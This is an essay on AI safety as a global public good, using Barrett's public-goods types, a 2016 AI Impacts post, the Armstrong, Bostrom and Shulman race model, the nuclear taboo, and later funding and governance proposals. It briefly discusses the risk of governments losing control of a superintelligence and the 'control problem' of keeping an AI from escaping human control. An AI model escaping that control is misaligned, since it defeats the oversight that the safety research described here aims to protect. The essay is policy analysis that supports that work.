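# AI safety as a global public good: the 2016 AI Impacts argument and its later use

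## Why some global public goods are supplied and others are not

A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others (non-rivalry) and that nobody can be prevented from using (non-excludability). The economist Scott Barrett, in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), gives the example of a meteor shower. One person's view of it doesn't reduce anyone else's, and if the neighbours dim their lights, everybody sees better, including people who left their own lights on. A global public good is one whose benefits reach people in all or nearly all countries, such as slowing climate change or eradicating a disease.

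Public goods are undersupplied mainly because they are non-excludable. People who will benefit whether or not they contribute have a reason to let others contribute instead, which economists call free riding. If enough people do this, too little of the good is supplied, or none at all, and everyone is worse off than if they had all contributed.

Within a country, the government can force people to contribute to public goods. It taxes them to pay for an army whether or not they would have contributed voluntarily, and some governments also conscript soldiers. Nobody has that power over countries. The United Nations cannot tax its members, and states join treaties only if they choose to. Barrett uses the SARS outbreak of 2003 to show the harm this can cause. The Chinese authorities kept the outbreak secret, and within weeks the disease had spread around the world. The secrecy broke no international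 rule, because the health regulations of the time required countries to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever.

### How much is the right amount

More of a public good is not always better, since it has to be paid for. Barrett's benchmark is the amount that gives the world as a whole the largest benefit after costs. To find it, keep adding to the good for as long as a little more is worth more to everybody together than it costs, and stop when the two are equal:

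MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

Here MB₁ is the marginal benefit to country 1, or what one more unit is worth to it, and MC is the marginal cost, or what that unit costs to produce. Economists call this equation the Samuelson condition, after Paul Samuelson, who set it out in 1954. A country that decides alone counts only its own benefit, so it stops producing much earlier, where MB₁ = MC.

Suppose three countries share a good that costs 6 per unit, and that once X units exist, a little more is worth 10 − X per unit to each country. A country acting for itself buys until 10 − X = 6, which is 4 units. Once 4 units exist, no country will pay for more, whoever bought them. The three together should buy until 3 × (10 − X) = 6, which is 8 units. The good is underprovided, because more units would be worth their cost to the three countries combined. Underprovided goods can still be supplied in part,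 and in this example half the right amount exists.

Other goods, such as the eradication of a disease, are all-or-nothing. If B₁, the benefit to the country that gains most, is greater than the cost C, that country has reason to pay for it all. If B₁ is less than C but the benefits to all countries add up to more than C, the good is worth supplying, but no country will do it alone. Barrett thinks countries will probably still supply such a good, provided they coordinate their contributions, as European governments did when they founded the physics laboratory CERN under a 1953 treaty.

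### Five types of global public good

In his book *Why Cooperate?* (2007), Barrett sorts global public goods into five types, according to whose effort the supply depends on. Three of them have an earlier version in the work of the economist Jack Hirshleifer. Public-good theory had usually assumed that the amount available is the sum of what everyone contributes. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that other rules matter in practice. With X for the amount that everyone enjoys and x₁, x₂, x₃ for the contributions of three countries, the rules are:

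- Single best effort (Hirshleifer's "best shot"): X = max(x₁, x₂, x₃)
- Weakest link: X = min(x₁, x₂, x₃)
- Aggregate effort: X = x₁ + x₂ + x₃

Barrett's other types are mutual restraint, where countries agree on what not to do, and coordination, where they agree on a common way of doing something.

### Single best effort: asteroid defence

Suppose a project costs 10 and is worth 15 to one country, 8 to a second and 4 to a third. The first country gains 5 by building it alone, and the other two benefit without paying. One country is willing to build it because the benefits are unequal. If the same total of 27 were split evenly, each country would get 9, which is less than the cost, and none would build the project alone.

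Barrett's standard example is an asteroid. In a commentary for Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, he imagines that astronomers discover a massive asteroid due to hit the Earth in 25 years and almost certain to wipe out humanity. He is confident that someone would pay to deflect it, because a single country would gain enough to do the job by itself. In his view, the only real limit is whether the engineering works.

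Hirshleifer's result seems to suggest the opposite. He found that free riding does more damage under the best-shot rule than under the ordinary sum. When only the largest effort counts, a second country's spending is wasted, so each country has a strong reason to hold back if it expects another to act. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested this in laboratory experiments where the players moved in turn, and the results strongly confirmed the theory.

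The two positions are compatible, I think most economists would agree, once the size of the stakes comes in.

In Barrett's story, the benefit to any one large country is its own survival, which far exceeds the cost, so waiting for another country to act would be reckless. When the benefits are smaller or less certain, waiting looks more attractive. Jonathan Anomaly (2009), in a review of *Why Cooperate?*, argues that single-best-effort goods will still tend to be in short supply without coordination, because leaders would rather let other countries that could afford it pay. If the second country's benefit in the example were 12 instead of 8, each country would build the project if it had to, but would hope that the other went first.

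Current spending on planetary defence supports part of this. The United States does most of the work, much as Barrett's reasoning would suggest. NASA paid for the first test of asteroid deflection, the 2022 DART mission, which cost $324.5 million according to Axios' *Who's really spending longtermist billions* (2022). Other countries have begun to contribute. The Washington Times (2026) reported that a European spacecraft was on its way to study the results of DART and that China planned its own deflection test for 2027.

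Finding the asteroids has gone less well. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of the near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by 2020. Dreier (2019), in *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*, notes that Congress provided no money with the order, and that the search received less than $4 million a year for five years. By April 2025 NASA had found about 45% of the objects, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). NEO Surveyor, a space telescope designed to complete the search, has been delayed from 2026 to 2028, and its expected cost has risen from $1 billion to $1.6 billion. NASA was still building the telescope in October (NASA, 2026).

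So the richest candidate has fallen well short of its own target, and the shortfall against the global benchmark is probably larger, since the rest of the world would benefit too. Waiting for other countries may not be the reason. An internal NASA assessment cited by the Inspector General attributes the shortfall to competition with prominent missions such as Mars Sample Return, and to the low priority that planetary scientists long gave the subject. Barrett's example also differs from the real problem, because his asteroid has a known arrival date, while NASA is looking for objects that may never come near us. Barrett himself said in the Richmond Fed's *Asteroid Defense and Types of Public Goods* (2015) that medium-sized asteroids are the much bigger risk, because they are more common.

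### Weakest link: smallpox

If three countries contribute 5, 5 and 1 to a weakest-link good, everyone gets a level of 1, and the first two countries have each wasted 4 units. A country has little reason to free ride here, since contributing less than the others reduces its own benefit too.

In the earlier example, each unit still costs a country 6, but now all three have to pay for it, so raising the level by one costs 18 in total. The right amount is where 3 × (10 − X) = 18, which is 4 units. Each country would also choose 4 units for its own sake, as long as it trusts the others to do the same. This is why Hirshleifer found underprovision to be considerably milder for weakest-link goods.

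Smallpox eradication fits the pattern. Barrett writes that the disease was killing over a million people a year when the campaign began, almost all of them in poor countries. Rich countries also gained, because eradication let them stop using a vaccine that was costly and carried risks. But every country had to succeed. The last case of endemic smallpox occurred in Somalia in 1977, and health workers had to isolate the patient and vaccinate his contacts. Somalia's government fell in 1991, and Barrett, writing in 2007, doubted that the world could have eradicated the disease after that.

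Shared interest may not be enough to supply a global public good, even where every government functions. Caparrós and Finus (2020), in *The Corona-Pandemic*, cite experiments in which identical players did not reliably reach a high level of provision, although all of them stood to gain from it. When countries differ, some may also prefer a lower level than the rest want. The others then have a reason to help the country that lags behind, and Anomaly treats this as an argument for supporting the development and stability of weak states generally.

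### Aggregate effort: Montreal and Kyoto

Now suppose each of the three countries can make a cut in pollution that costs it 10 and is worth 4 to every country, including itself. The cut is worth 12 in total, so it should happen, but the country that makes it loses 6, so none does. If all three made the cut, each would pay 10, receive 12 and finish 2 ahead. Even then, any one of them could do better by quitting, because it would receive 8 from the others' cuts and pay nothing.

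The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, overcame this problem, but the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, on greenhouse gases, did not. Barrett attributes much of the difference to enforcement. Once enough countries had signed, Montreal restricted trade with those that had not. In the example, a trade penalty of more than 6 would make joining worthwhile for every country. Kyoto had nothing comparable. The United States never ratified it, China joined without having to cut its emissions, and Canada was exceeding its limit by more than 30% when Barrett wrote his commentary.

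Parties to a climate treaty could in principle punish a defector by polluting more themselves, but Barrett explains that this threat is weak. Two countries that share a lake can each credibly promise to keep it clean only while the other does. When there are many countries, if they start polluting again to punish one, they hurt all the others too, so they are unlikely to do it. When the United States stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol, the other parties went ahead without it.

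Anomaly finds this plausible but incomplete, because it does not explain why governments wrote such different treaties. He attributes the difference partly to cost. Cheap and effective substitutes existed for the ozone-destroying chemicals, while cleaner energy was expensive, especially for poor countries, and energy companies lobbied against the change. If the cut in the example cost 3 instead of 10, each country would make it for its own benefit of 4, even without a treaty. Since Montreal had both the sanctions and the cheap substitutes, we cannot tell from comparing it with Kyoto how much the sanctions achieved by themselves.

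### Coordination and mutual restraint

Coordination is the easiest case to enforce. The Carnegie Council's *Why Cooperate?* (2007), an announcement of a talk by Barrett, mentions coordinating international time. Countries may disagree about which standard to pick, but once most use one, a country that departs from it mainly inconveniences itself.

Under mutual restraint, each country always has an incentive to break the rule. Suppose there are three countries, and breaking the rule gains the breaker 5 and makes each of the others lose 4. If all three keep the rule, each stays at 0. But a country gains 5 by breaking it whether or not the others do, so in a single round all three break it. Each then gains 5, loses 8 because of the other two, and ends at minus 3. Keeping the rule requires no invention and may cost no money, but one rich and willing country cannot supply restraint on everyone's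 behalf. Restraint can still last, as the long record of countries not using nuclear weapons shows. It is more likely to last when countries face the same choice repeatedly and can see who broke the rule, because a breaker then has to weigh a gain of 5 now against minus 3 in the rounds that follow.

All of this assumes that the countries involved want the outcome. Anomaly criticises Barrett for treating international bans on therapeutic cloning and genetic enhancement as global public goods, when it is unclear how many people have any informed opinion about them. The arithmetic above applies only if everybody would see themselves as benefiting from a ban, and the fact that someone's moral theory recommends the ban does not show that they would.

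## The 2016 post: restraint is harder to secure than research

On 8 August 2016 AI Impacts, a small research project that studies when advanced AI might arrive and how it might affect the world, published a post called *Friendly AI as a global public good*. A copy from August 2025 lists Katja Grace as the author, while a copy from June 2026 with the same text lists Michael Wulfsohn.

The post applies Barrett's types to "friendly AI", meaning safe superintelligent AI deployed to benefit humanity. Superintelligence is AI that vastly surpasses human cognitive abilities. The first such system might give whoever controls it an unprecedented ability to shape the world, especially if AI progress suddenly speeds up in an "intelligence explosion".

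Since Barrett's framework concerns the incentives of national governments, the post considers only a future in which governments largely drive the development of superintelligence, through big state projects and regulation of private work. It contrasts this with 2016, when the technology industry led, and does not predict what companies would do if they stayed in charge. Others at the time also expected governments to take over. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as expecting governments to "out-resource any private company" once they got serious. The essay also notes that this might not happen, because AI could advance before any government noticed, or developers could hide or move to a country that protected them.

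### Friendly AI as several different goods

The post divides friendly AI into parts, because they belong to different types in Barrett's scheme.

The post first considers who gets the benefits. A government that controlled a superintelligence could use it for its own country alone, or for a smaller group such as the leader's political allies. It could build values that favour those people into the system, or simply give the system orders. Protecting everyone from this requires every government able to do it to hold back, which makes that protection a mutual restraint good. The post warns that a failure of restraint could itself be an existential catastrophe, depending on what the people in control want.

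Because other countries can foresee this danger, any country building superintelligence looks like a serious security threat, and its rivals have a reason to build it first. In a race, governments may put speed ahead of safety measures, which makes humanity more likely to lose control of the AI. The post predicts that the number of powerful countries will make this worse. If superintelligence is decades away, China and India may by then have far larger economies than the United States, and Brazil and Russia may rival its influence. Mistrust among so many powers with different values could easily undermine an agreement.

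The post then turns to technical problems, such as the value-loading problem (how to give an AI the right values) and the control problem (how to keep an AI from escaping human control). It classes these problems, taken by themselves, as a single best effort good, like asteroid defence, where some country often has enough at stake to do the work alone. It concludes that governments would probably make a substantial attempt to solve them if they were not racing, and that any extra work done in advance is "likely to be highly beneficial".

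The 2016 post predicts a serious effort on technical safety research. The problem it raises is how governments will treat each other. They may be too rushed to use the safety methods they have, or they may build a safe AI and keep the benefits for themselves. Better research would not prevent the latter, because a selfish government could do this even with a perfectly controllable AI. This argument differs from the claim that nobody pays for enough safety research because everyone benefits from it. The two are easy to confuse because the post opens by listing existential risk mitigation among the global public goods that the world supplies only partly or not at all.

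One good reason to expect "a substantial attempt", which the post doesn't mention, is that a government that lost control of its own superintelligence would be among the first victims, so it has a selfish reason to pay for safety. But a substantial attempt can still be much too small, as NASA's search for asteroids has been. A government could also persuade itself that its AI was safe when it wasn't, whereas an asteroid on a known course leaves little room for doubt.

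### How a race reduces safety

The post covers the race step in only a few sentences. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had already modelled it mathematically as a contest between n teams to build the first powerful AI.

Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ. The team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow the team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, which ranges from 0, when a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

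The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When μ is small, a weak team can overtake almost anyone by dropping its precautions, but doing so gains little when μ is large.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning, instead of losing to an equally careful rival, is worth s × e. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has just added ε to its own risk of disaster. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

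se/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With two bitter enemies (e = 1) and μ = 1, each chooses s = 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five, it is 80%. Halving the enmity removes the risk for two teams and reduces it to 60% for five.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

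| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In this model, the danger is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a result that surprised the authors. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins. If its lead over the second team is Δ, it chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, because with any more caution the second team would find it worthwhile to overtake. The danger is therefore greater when the race is close. More teams usually means more danger too, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more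 teams.

This supports the race step and also connects the two kinds of restraint the post calls for. Enmity (e) is just a number in the model, but the post gives a reason for it to be high: the fear that the winner will keep everything. If governments trusted one another to share the benefits, e would fall and each would take more care, so an agreement about who benefits would also be a safety measure.

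In the model, though, technical research can help even if nobody secures any restraint, provided that it reduces how much precautions slow development and doesn't merely make safety possible. Halving the speed lost to the same precautions is mathematically the same as doubling μ. For two bitter enemies who know nothing about anyone's capability, going from μ = 1 to μ = 2 lowers the chance of disaster from 50% to zero. Armstrong and colleagues don't make this calculation, but they suggest directing research towards approaches where risk-taking gains little.

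I would not put weight on the exact percentages.

The model assumes that precautions always slow a team down, that the first team to finish wins outright, and that every team knows exactly how much risk it is taking. A team that underestimated the danger would presumably take fewer precautions. An enmity of 1 is also extreme, since it means that a government considers a rival's working AI as bad as a catastrophe. Specialists also disagree about whether the race is the main problem. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House and RAND, 2025), which is mostly about the United States and China, presents differing views on whether the greatest risks come from the race itself or from the ambiguous period before anyone has built human-level AI.

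### World government and treaties

If the problem is that nobody can force governments to cooperate, a world government would solve it. The post calls this a "silver bullet" but says a world government is unlikely to emerge before superintelligence. It adds that supporting progress toward one may help, though probably not enough.

A treaty is more realistic. According to the post, one could be effective if countries could enforce it, and the post cites Shulman (2009), *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, on how they might do so. Several authors had wanted regulation to slow AI down so that people would have time to make it safe. Their opponents replied that competition between jurisdictions would defeat any such attempt, and sometimes pointed to failures to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Shulman examined how intelligent software differs from nuclear weapons in this respect. The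 Center on Long-Term Risk cites the paper in arguing that countries will find it harder to hide a forbidden project as government surveillance improves.

The post concedes that even a perfectly enforceable treaty binds only the countries that join. This limit matters more for an AI treaty than it did for the Kyoto Protocol. When the United States stayed out of Kyoto, the other countries' cuts still did some good, but a single country that stayed out of an AI treaty could win the race while the members were being careful.

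Inspections to catch cheating also show countries how close the race is, because each has to let the others see what it is building. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, that knowledge increases the danger when enmity is high. It can be safer than secrecy when enmity is low and skill matters little, so inspections may work best between countries that already get on fairly well. But Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

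### The nuclear taboo

The post's most developed remedy is a norm modelled on the taboo against using nuclear weapons, an example it takes from Barrett's *Why Cooperate?*. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although doing so would often have brought a military advantage, for instance against a country without nuclear weapons. Barrett's explanation, as the post summarises it, is that strong aversion to these weapons deters countries from using them. The user would badly damage its international reputation, and in the extreme case it would end the taboo and bring on a nuclear war.

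The post says the taboo was not inevitable. It arose partly because governments on all sides understood how serious a nuclear war would be. If every country trying to build superintelligence understood its effects equally well, a similar taboo might form, perhaps helped by a treaty. The arrangement would have to require proper safety measures and ensure that all of humanity got a fair share of the benefits.

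The political scientist Nina Tannenwald, who has studied the taboo most closely, defines it in *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (2005) as a de facto prohibition on using nuclear weapons first. She distinguishes the belief that using them is wrong from the fact that nobody has used them. She calls the taboo a "bright line" norm because a country has either used a nuclear weapon or it hasn't, and anyone who crosses the line is immediately in a new world.

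Many American leaders expected the use of nuclear weapons to become accepted. In 1956 Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted that people everywhere would accept it as soon as they could get hold of the weapons. Tannenwald thinks that fear of retaliation only partly explains why this didn't happen. A tentative taboo had begun to emerge before the superpowers reached a stalemate in the 1960s, and the United States resisted it because it wanted to keep the option of using the bomb. Much of the pressure came from a worldwide protest movement, the United Nations and countries without nuclear weapons. Tannenwald's *The Nuclear Taboo* examines four occasions when American leaders considered nuclear use: Japan in 1945, Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf War of 1991. None of these wars was against a country that could have struck the United States with nuclear weapons,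 which makes simple deterrence a less satisfying explanation.

### Would Americans support using the bomb?

Surveys of the American public suggest that the aversion to using nuclear weapons is much weaker than the word "taboo" implies. The survey experiment in *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) found that people judged nuclear use mostly by its military usefulness and did not treat it as unthinkable.

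Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, then tested a harder case, an imaginary war with Iran that posed a choice like President Truman's in 1945. They describe the design in *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, a later exchange with critics. In 2015 a representative sample of Americans chose between continuing a ground invasion, which would kill about 20,000 American soldiers, and a nuclear attack on an Iranian city, which would kill about 100,000 civilians, and 56% chose the nuclear attack. In a different group, which read that conventional bombs would kill the same number of civilians, 67% preferred the bombing. Sagan told Stanford News (2017) that 60% would still approve of a nuclear attack that killed 2 million.

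The gap between 67% and 56% is the closest measure here of the taboo itself, because the number of dead is the same and only the weapon differs. It shows a small aversion, with about one person in nine minding the nuclear weapon more than the killing.

*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), a larger study with the same scenario, gives a less stark picture. The researchers surveyed 2,957 American adults online in 2024 and varied the expected number of American deaths. When the article mentioned no military deaths, 13.8% chose the strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, compared with 50% when 40,000 deaths were expected. Across the whole study, about 70% of choices were for continuing the ground war. Support for using the bomb also depended on the options offered. Among people whose only nuclear option at first was a strike that would kill 2 million, 27.6% wanted to use it. When the researchers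 added the smaller strike as an alternative, 40% wanted to use one or the other.

An obvious weakness of these experiments is that nothing is at stake. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) criticised them for using invented scenarios without real political context, and built their own around Donald Trump's actual statements on nuclear weapons during the 2016 election campaign. The surveys also provide little evidence of what would happen if the enemy could retaliate. An article in Lawfare describes experiments in the United States and India where between 37% and 54% of people supported nuclear use even when a foreign country carried it out, but none of the targets had nuclear weapons.

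More importantly, the public doesn't decide whether to launch. In 2026 the United States did fight Iran, and it did not use nuclear weapons. An essay in Inkstick attributes such restraint to the fact that using nuclear weapons against a much weaker country would harm a government's reputation and alliances more than any battlefield gain could justify. The war was a mild test, since it never threatened the survival of the United States. Still, the essay's explanation is close to Barrett's, and it doesn't require many people to feel moral horror at the weapon.

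Nobody knows how long governments will keep refraining from using nuclear weapons. *How Strong Is the Nuclear Taboo Today?* (Tannenwald 2018) considers the taboo widely shared but under pressure from the Trump administration and other nuclear-armed governments. *How Durable is the Nuclear Weapons Taboo?* (Gibbons and Lieber 2018) compares it with the twentieth-century norm against strategic bombing and concludes that it is far more fragile than most analysts think.

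### How well the comparison fits AI

Whether the taboo rests on revulsion or on reputation, it works because a nuclear explosion is impossible to miss, so everybody would know if someone broke it. A government that trained a superintelligence to favour its own allies might leave no visible sign, and outsiders who used the system could take a long time to notice. It's also hard to say at what point a government is seizing the benefits of AI, since governments normally use new technology to benefit their own citizens.

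The world had also seen what happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki by the time a taboo formed. The post's hope depends on governments understanding the effects of superintelligence equally well, but they would need to do so before anyone had built it. They might also disagree about those effects, and a government that expected the technology to be easy to control would see little reason to slow down.

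Punishment is a bigger problem, and I think it is the biggest. A government that used nuclear weapons against a weaker enemy would still need allies and trading partners afterwards. If superintelligence gives its owner as much power as the post supposes, the first government to seize it may have no reason to care what the others think.

The nuclear taboo also restricts governments less than an AI taboo would. Tannenwald points out that it does not entirely forbid countries to acquire nuclear weapons or prepare to use them. A norm that prevented a reckless AI race would have to govern how countries build the technology. Its nearest nuclear equivalent is non-proliferation, which the post describes as difficult, because many countries have strong incentives to keep a deterrent.

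In the post, a taboo would come from agreement among the countries capable of building superintelligence. Tannenwald's history is more encouraging about where a norm could come from, because the nuclear taboo grew largely out of pressure from protesters and states without the bomb, while the United States government still opposed it. But that took well over a decade, and the countries and campaigners who wanted an AI taboo might not have as long.

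## The later view: safety research is underfunded because everyone benefits

The 2016 post predicted that governments would make a serious attempt at the technical problems. Later writers who call AI safety a public good usually start with a concern about funding. A company that makes its AI safer pays the whole cost, in researchers, computing power and delayed products. The benefit goes to everyone the AI might have harmed, including people who never bought anything from the company. Rivals can also copy any safety methods the company publishes. Companies are therefore likely to invest too little in safety.

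The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the argument before the post appeared, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), and applied it to every risk that could destroy humanity's future. Even a large country that reduces such a risk captures only a small part of the value. Bostrom added that a world government would have the same problem, because most of the people who would benefit have not been born and cannot pay.

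### The argument at its strongest

Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023), in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, applied the argument to the data that developers use to train AI systems. They proposed a public data trust, a national body that would control this data and charge commercial developers for using it. Data that mainly makes a system safer, such as records of which answers people judged less harmful, is often very expensive to collect, and a developer who spends time on it may fall behind one who doesn't. Chan and colleagues wanted the trust to pay for such data and publish it for anyone to use.

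Chan and colleagues admit that this depends on how customers behave. If people abandoned unsafe products, developers would have their own reason to pay for safety. But they find it plausible that people will keep using a product that has enabled misuse, because it is still useful. A developer can also stop rivals from free riding on its safety data by keeping the data secret. The underfunding argument still holds in that case, because the developer can't charge bystanders for the protection they get.

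Exploratory research is probably the clearest case, because the costs come at the start, success is uncertain, and the findings spread to competitors. Governments give research grants in other fields for much the same reasons. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests an unusual way to share the cost. If the law made AI companies insure themselves through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, they would in effect all be paying into a joint venture on safety research.

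The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that the incentive is even weaker when nobody can trace a harm to its source, or when the harm appears years later. Selling through other businesses can also weaken it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies an AI model to competing firms, which build products on it. The supplier may invest too little in safety because it doesn't receive the full value its investment creates for the others. The competing firms, by contrast, generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.

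### A willing buyer can still buy too little

All of this is compatible with the 2016 post. Suppose safety research comes in units that cost 10 each. The leading developer gains less from each successive unit. The rest of the world gains more in total, but it consists of many small actors, and no unit is worth 10 to any one of them.

| Unit | Worth to the leader | Worth to everyone else | Total worth | Cost |
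|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 30 | 42 | 10 |
| Second | 8 | 20 | 28 | 10 |
| Third | 4 | 10 | 14 | 10 |

The leader buys only the first unit, and nobody else buys any. But the efficient amount depends on the total benefit, so all three units are worth buying. The two missing units would have cost 20 and been worth 42, so the world loses 22 by going without them. The leader has made a real attempt for selfish reasons, as the post predicted governments would, but research is still underprovided.

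The post's asteroid comparison treats safety research as a job that somebody either does or doesn't do, while the underfunding argument treats it as something the world can have more or less of. The asteroid comparison fits better if safety comes from one decisive breakthrough, and the underfunding argument fits better if it comes from many findings that each lower the risk a little.

In this example, the leader would buy the second unit if others contributed 2 towards it, and the third if they contributed 6. This would fix the shortfall, and the rest of the world would pay a total of 8 for research worth 30 to it. However, each small actor would prefer the others to pay.

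In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) proposed an institution that could collect such contributions. Their AI Safety Project would resemble CERN, with its own engineers and computing power. It would recruit leading experts and get access to advanced models through agreements with the companies that own them. The project would publish its safety findings, but it could reserve commercially valuable inventions for member countries or license them cheaply to members. This would reduce free riding, because countries that stayed out would miss these benefits.

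The underfunding argument is a small part of the proposal. Ho and colleagues make it in a footnote, saying that AI safety "may be underfunded by default" because it is a public good. Their main reason for the project is that more resources and better coordination would speed up research. They are unsure it would work, because companies might refuse to share their most valuable models and the project could draw safety researchers away from the companies where they are most useful.

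### One phrase, several goods

In 2024 several international groups described some aspect of AI as a global public good, but they meant different things. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a March 2025 paper by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, compared four of these groups' documents. The paper came from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and other institutes.

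According to Blomquist and colleagues, a Chinese report released at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024 treats the ability to govern AI as a global public good, because countries can learn from each other's policies. The Manhattan Declaration, which 21 researchers and policy specialists signed that September, uses the term mainly for scientific understanding of AI, although Blomquist and colleagues also describe the declaration as promoting AI itself as a global public good. The UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI used the term for pooled scientific knowledge, but Blomquist and colleagues think its report extends the idea to standards, training and infrastructure.

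The fourth document came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading scientists from China and the West. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, which participants agreed to in Venice in September 2024, calls AI safety itself a global public good because the risks are global. Global risk alone doesn't show that safety will be underprovided, since one country may have enough reason to prevent a global danger on its own, as in Barrett's asteroid story.

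The participants made three proposals:

- National safety authorities would agree on how to prepare for emergencies. They would register models, report incidents and set tripwires, which are warning signs that trigger a response.
- Developers would have to make a convincing case that a model is safe before deploying it, if its capabilities exceeded a set level. Independent auditors would check their claims.
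- Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay into global funds for research on safety and on verification, meaning ways for states to check what developers and other states claim. The funds should grow to a "significant fraction" of worldwide spending on AI research and development.

Of the three proposals, only the research funds address underfunding. The other two limit what developers can do. In the longer term, the participants wanted an international regime to prevent anyone from developing models that could cause a global catastrophe. They also suggested making market access conditional on following global standards, much like the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions. The scientists in Venice were therefore asking for both research and restraint under the name of AI safety, while the 2016 post separates the two.

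Blomquist and colleagues also make the underfunding argument, and they apply it to countries as well as companies. They think the public goods framing could help justify public money and international coordination, and that AI policy could borrow institutions from climate and health policy.

Like Barrett, they distinguish goods by whose effort matters. They treat common standards for assessing safety as an aggregate effort good, because developers could otherwise move to countries with looser rules. They treat basic monitoring as a weakest link good, because an unsafe system built in one country can cause harm everywhere. Their single best effort goods are breakthroughs such as better formal verification (mathematical proof that software does what its designers specified).

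Blomquist and colleagues leave out mutual restraint, the type that matters most in the 2016 post, although they describe how states may neglect safety for fear that rivals will pull ahead. They come closer to the post in thinking that great powers might supply AI safety as a "privileged group", the economist Mancur Olson's term for actors who gain enough from a public good to supply it whatever others do. They cite neither Barrett nor the post, so this similarity is not evidence that the post influenced them. They do cite the 2006 final report of the task force for which Barrett wrote a chapter.

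*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) applies the idea to difficult tests of AI systems. Whoever pays for a good test receives only part of its value, because regulators, customers and other researchers rely on the results too. The paper predicts that the problem will get worse as AI improves, since developers will need harder tests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts more weight on common interest. An accident anywhere could hurt people everywhere and turn the public against AI, so even competitors gain from working together on some safety research.

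The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who helped convene the Venice meeting, now applies the phrase to AI itself. In his Digitalist Papers essay *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (2025), he argues that societies should manage transformative AI as a global public good. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) summarises a talk in which he made a similar appeal and warned against leaving advanced AI to market forces or rivalry between countries.

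Advanced AI is not a public good in the economic sense, because companies can refuse access to anyone who doesn't pay. Bengio is instead making a claim about how people should treat it. In one way, though, the essay is closer to the 2016 post than the underfunding argument is, because one of the three dangers in it is that strong actors will concentrate power in their own hands.

### How much money goes to safety

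Philanthropic spending on AI safety is growing quickly from a small base. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 list of grant-makers, puts 2025 giving by the largest, Coefficient Giving, at $400 million and projects $1 billion for 2026. The listed funders together gave roughly $550 million in 2025, and the list's figures imply about $1.8 billion for 2026. Many of these figures are guesses, and some of the money is counted twice because funders give to one another. The list leaves out what AI companies and governments spend on their own safety research.

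US private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). That is more than 500 times the philanthropic total. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that AI safety had the equivalent of 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, up from 400 in 2022. About 600 of the 1,100 did technical work. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, quote a 2024 estimate that 1–3% of AI publications are about safety.

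Spending inside the companies is harder to measure. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, assumes that a leading AI company devotes 5% of its computing power to safety research, but this figure is a model input, not a measurement. Gan also cites OpenAI's 2023 promise to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to work on controlling superintelligence, and a 2024 call by Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

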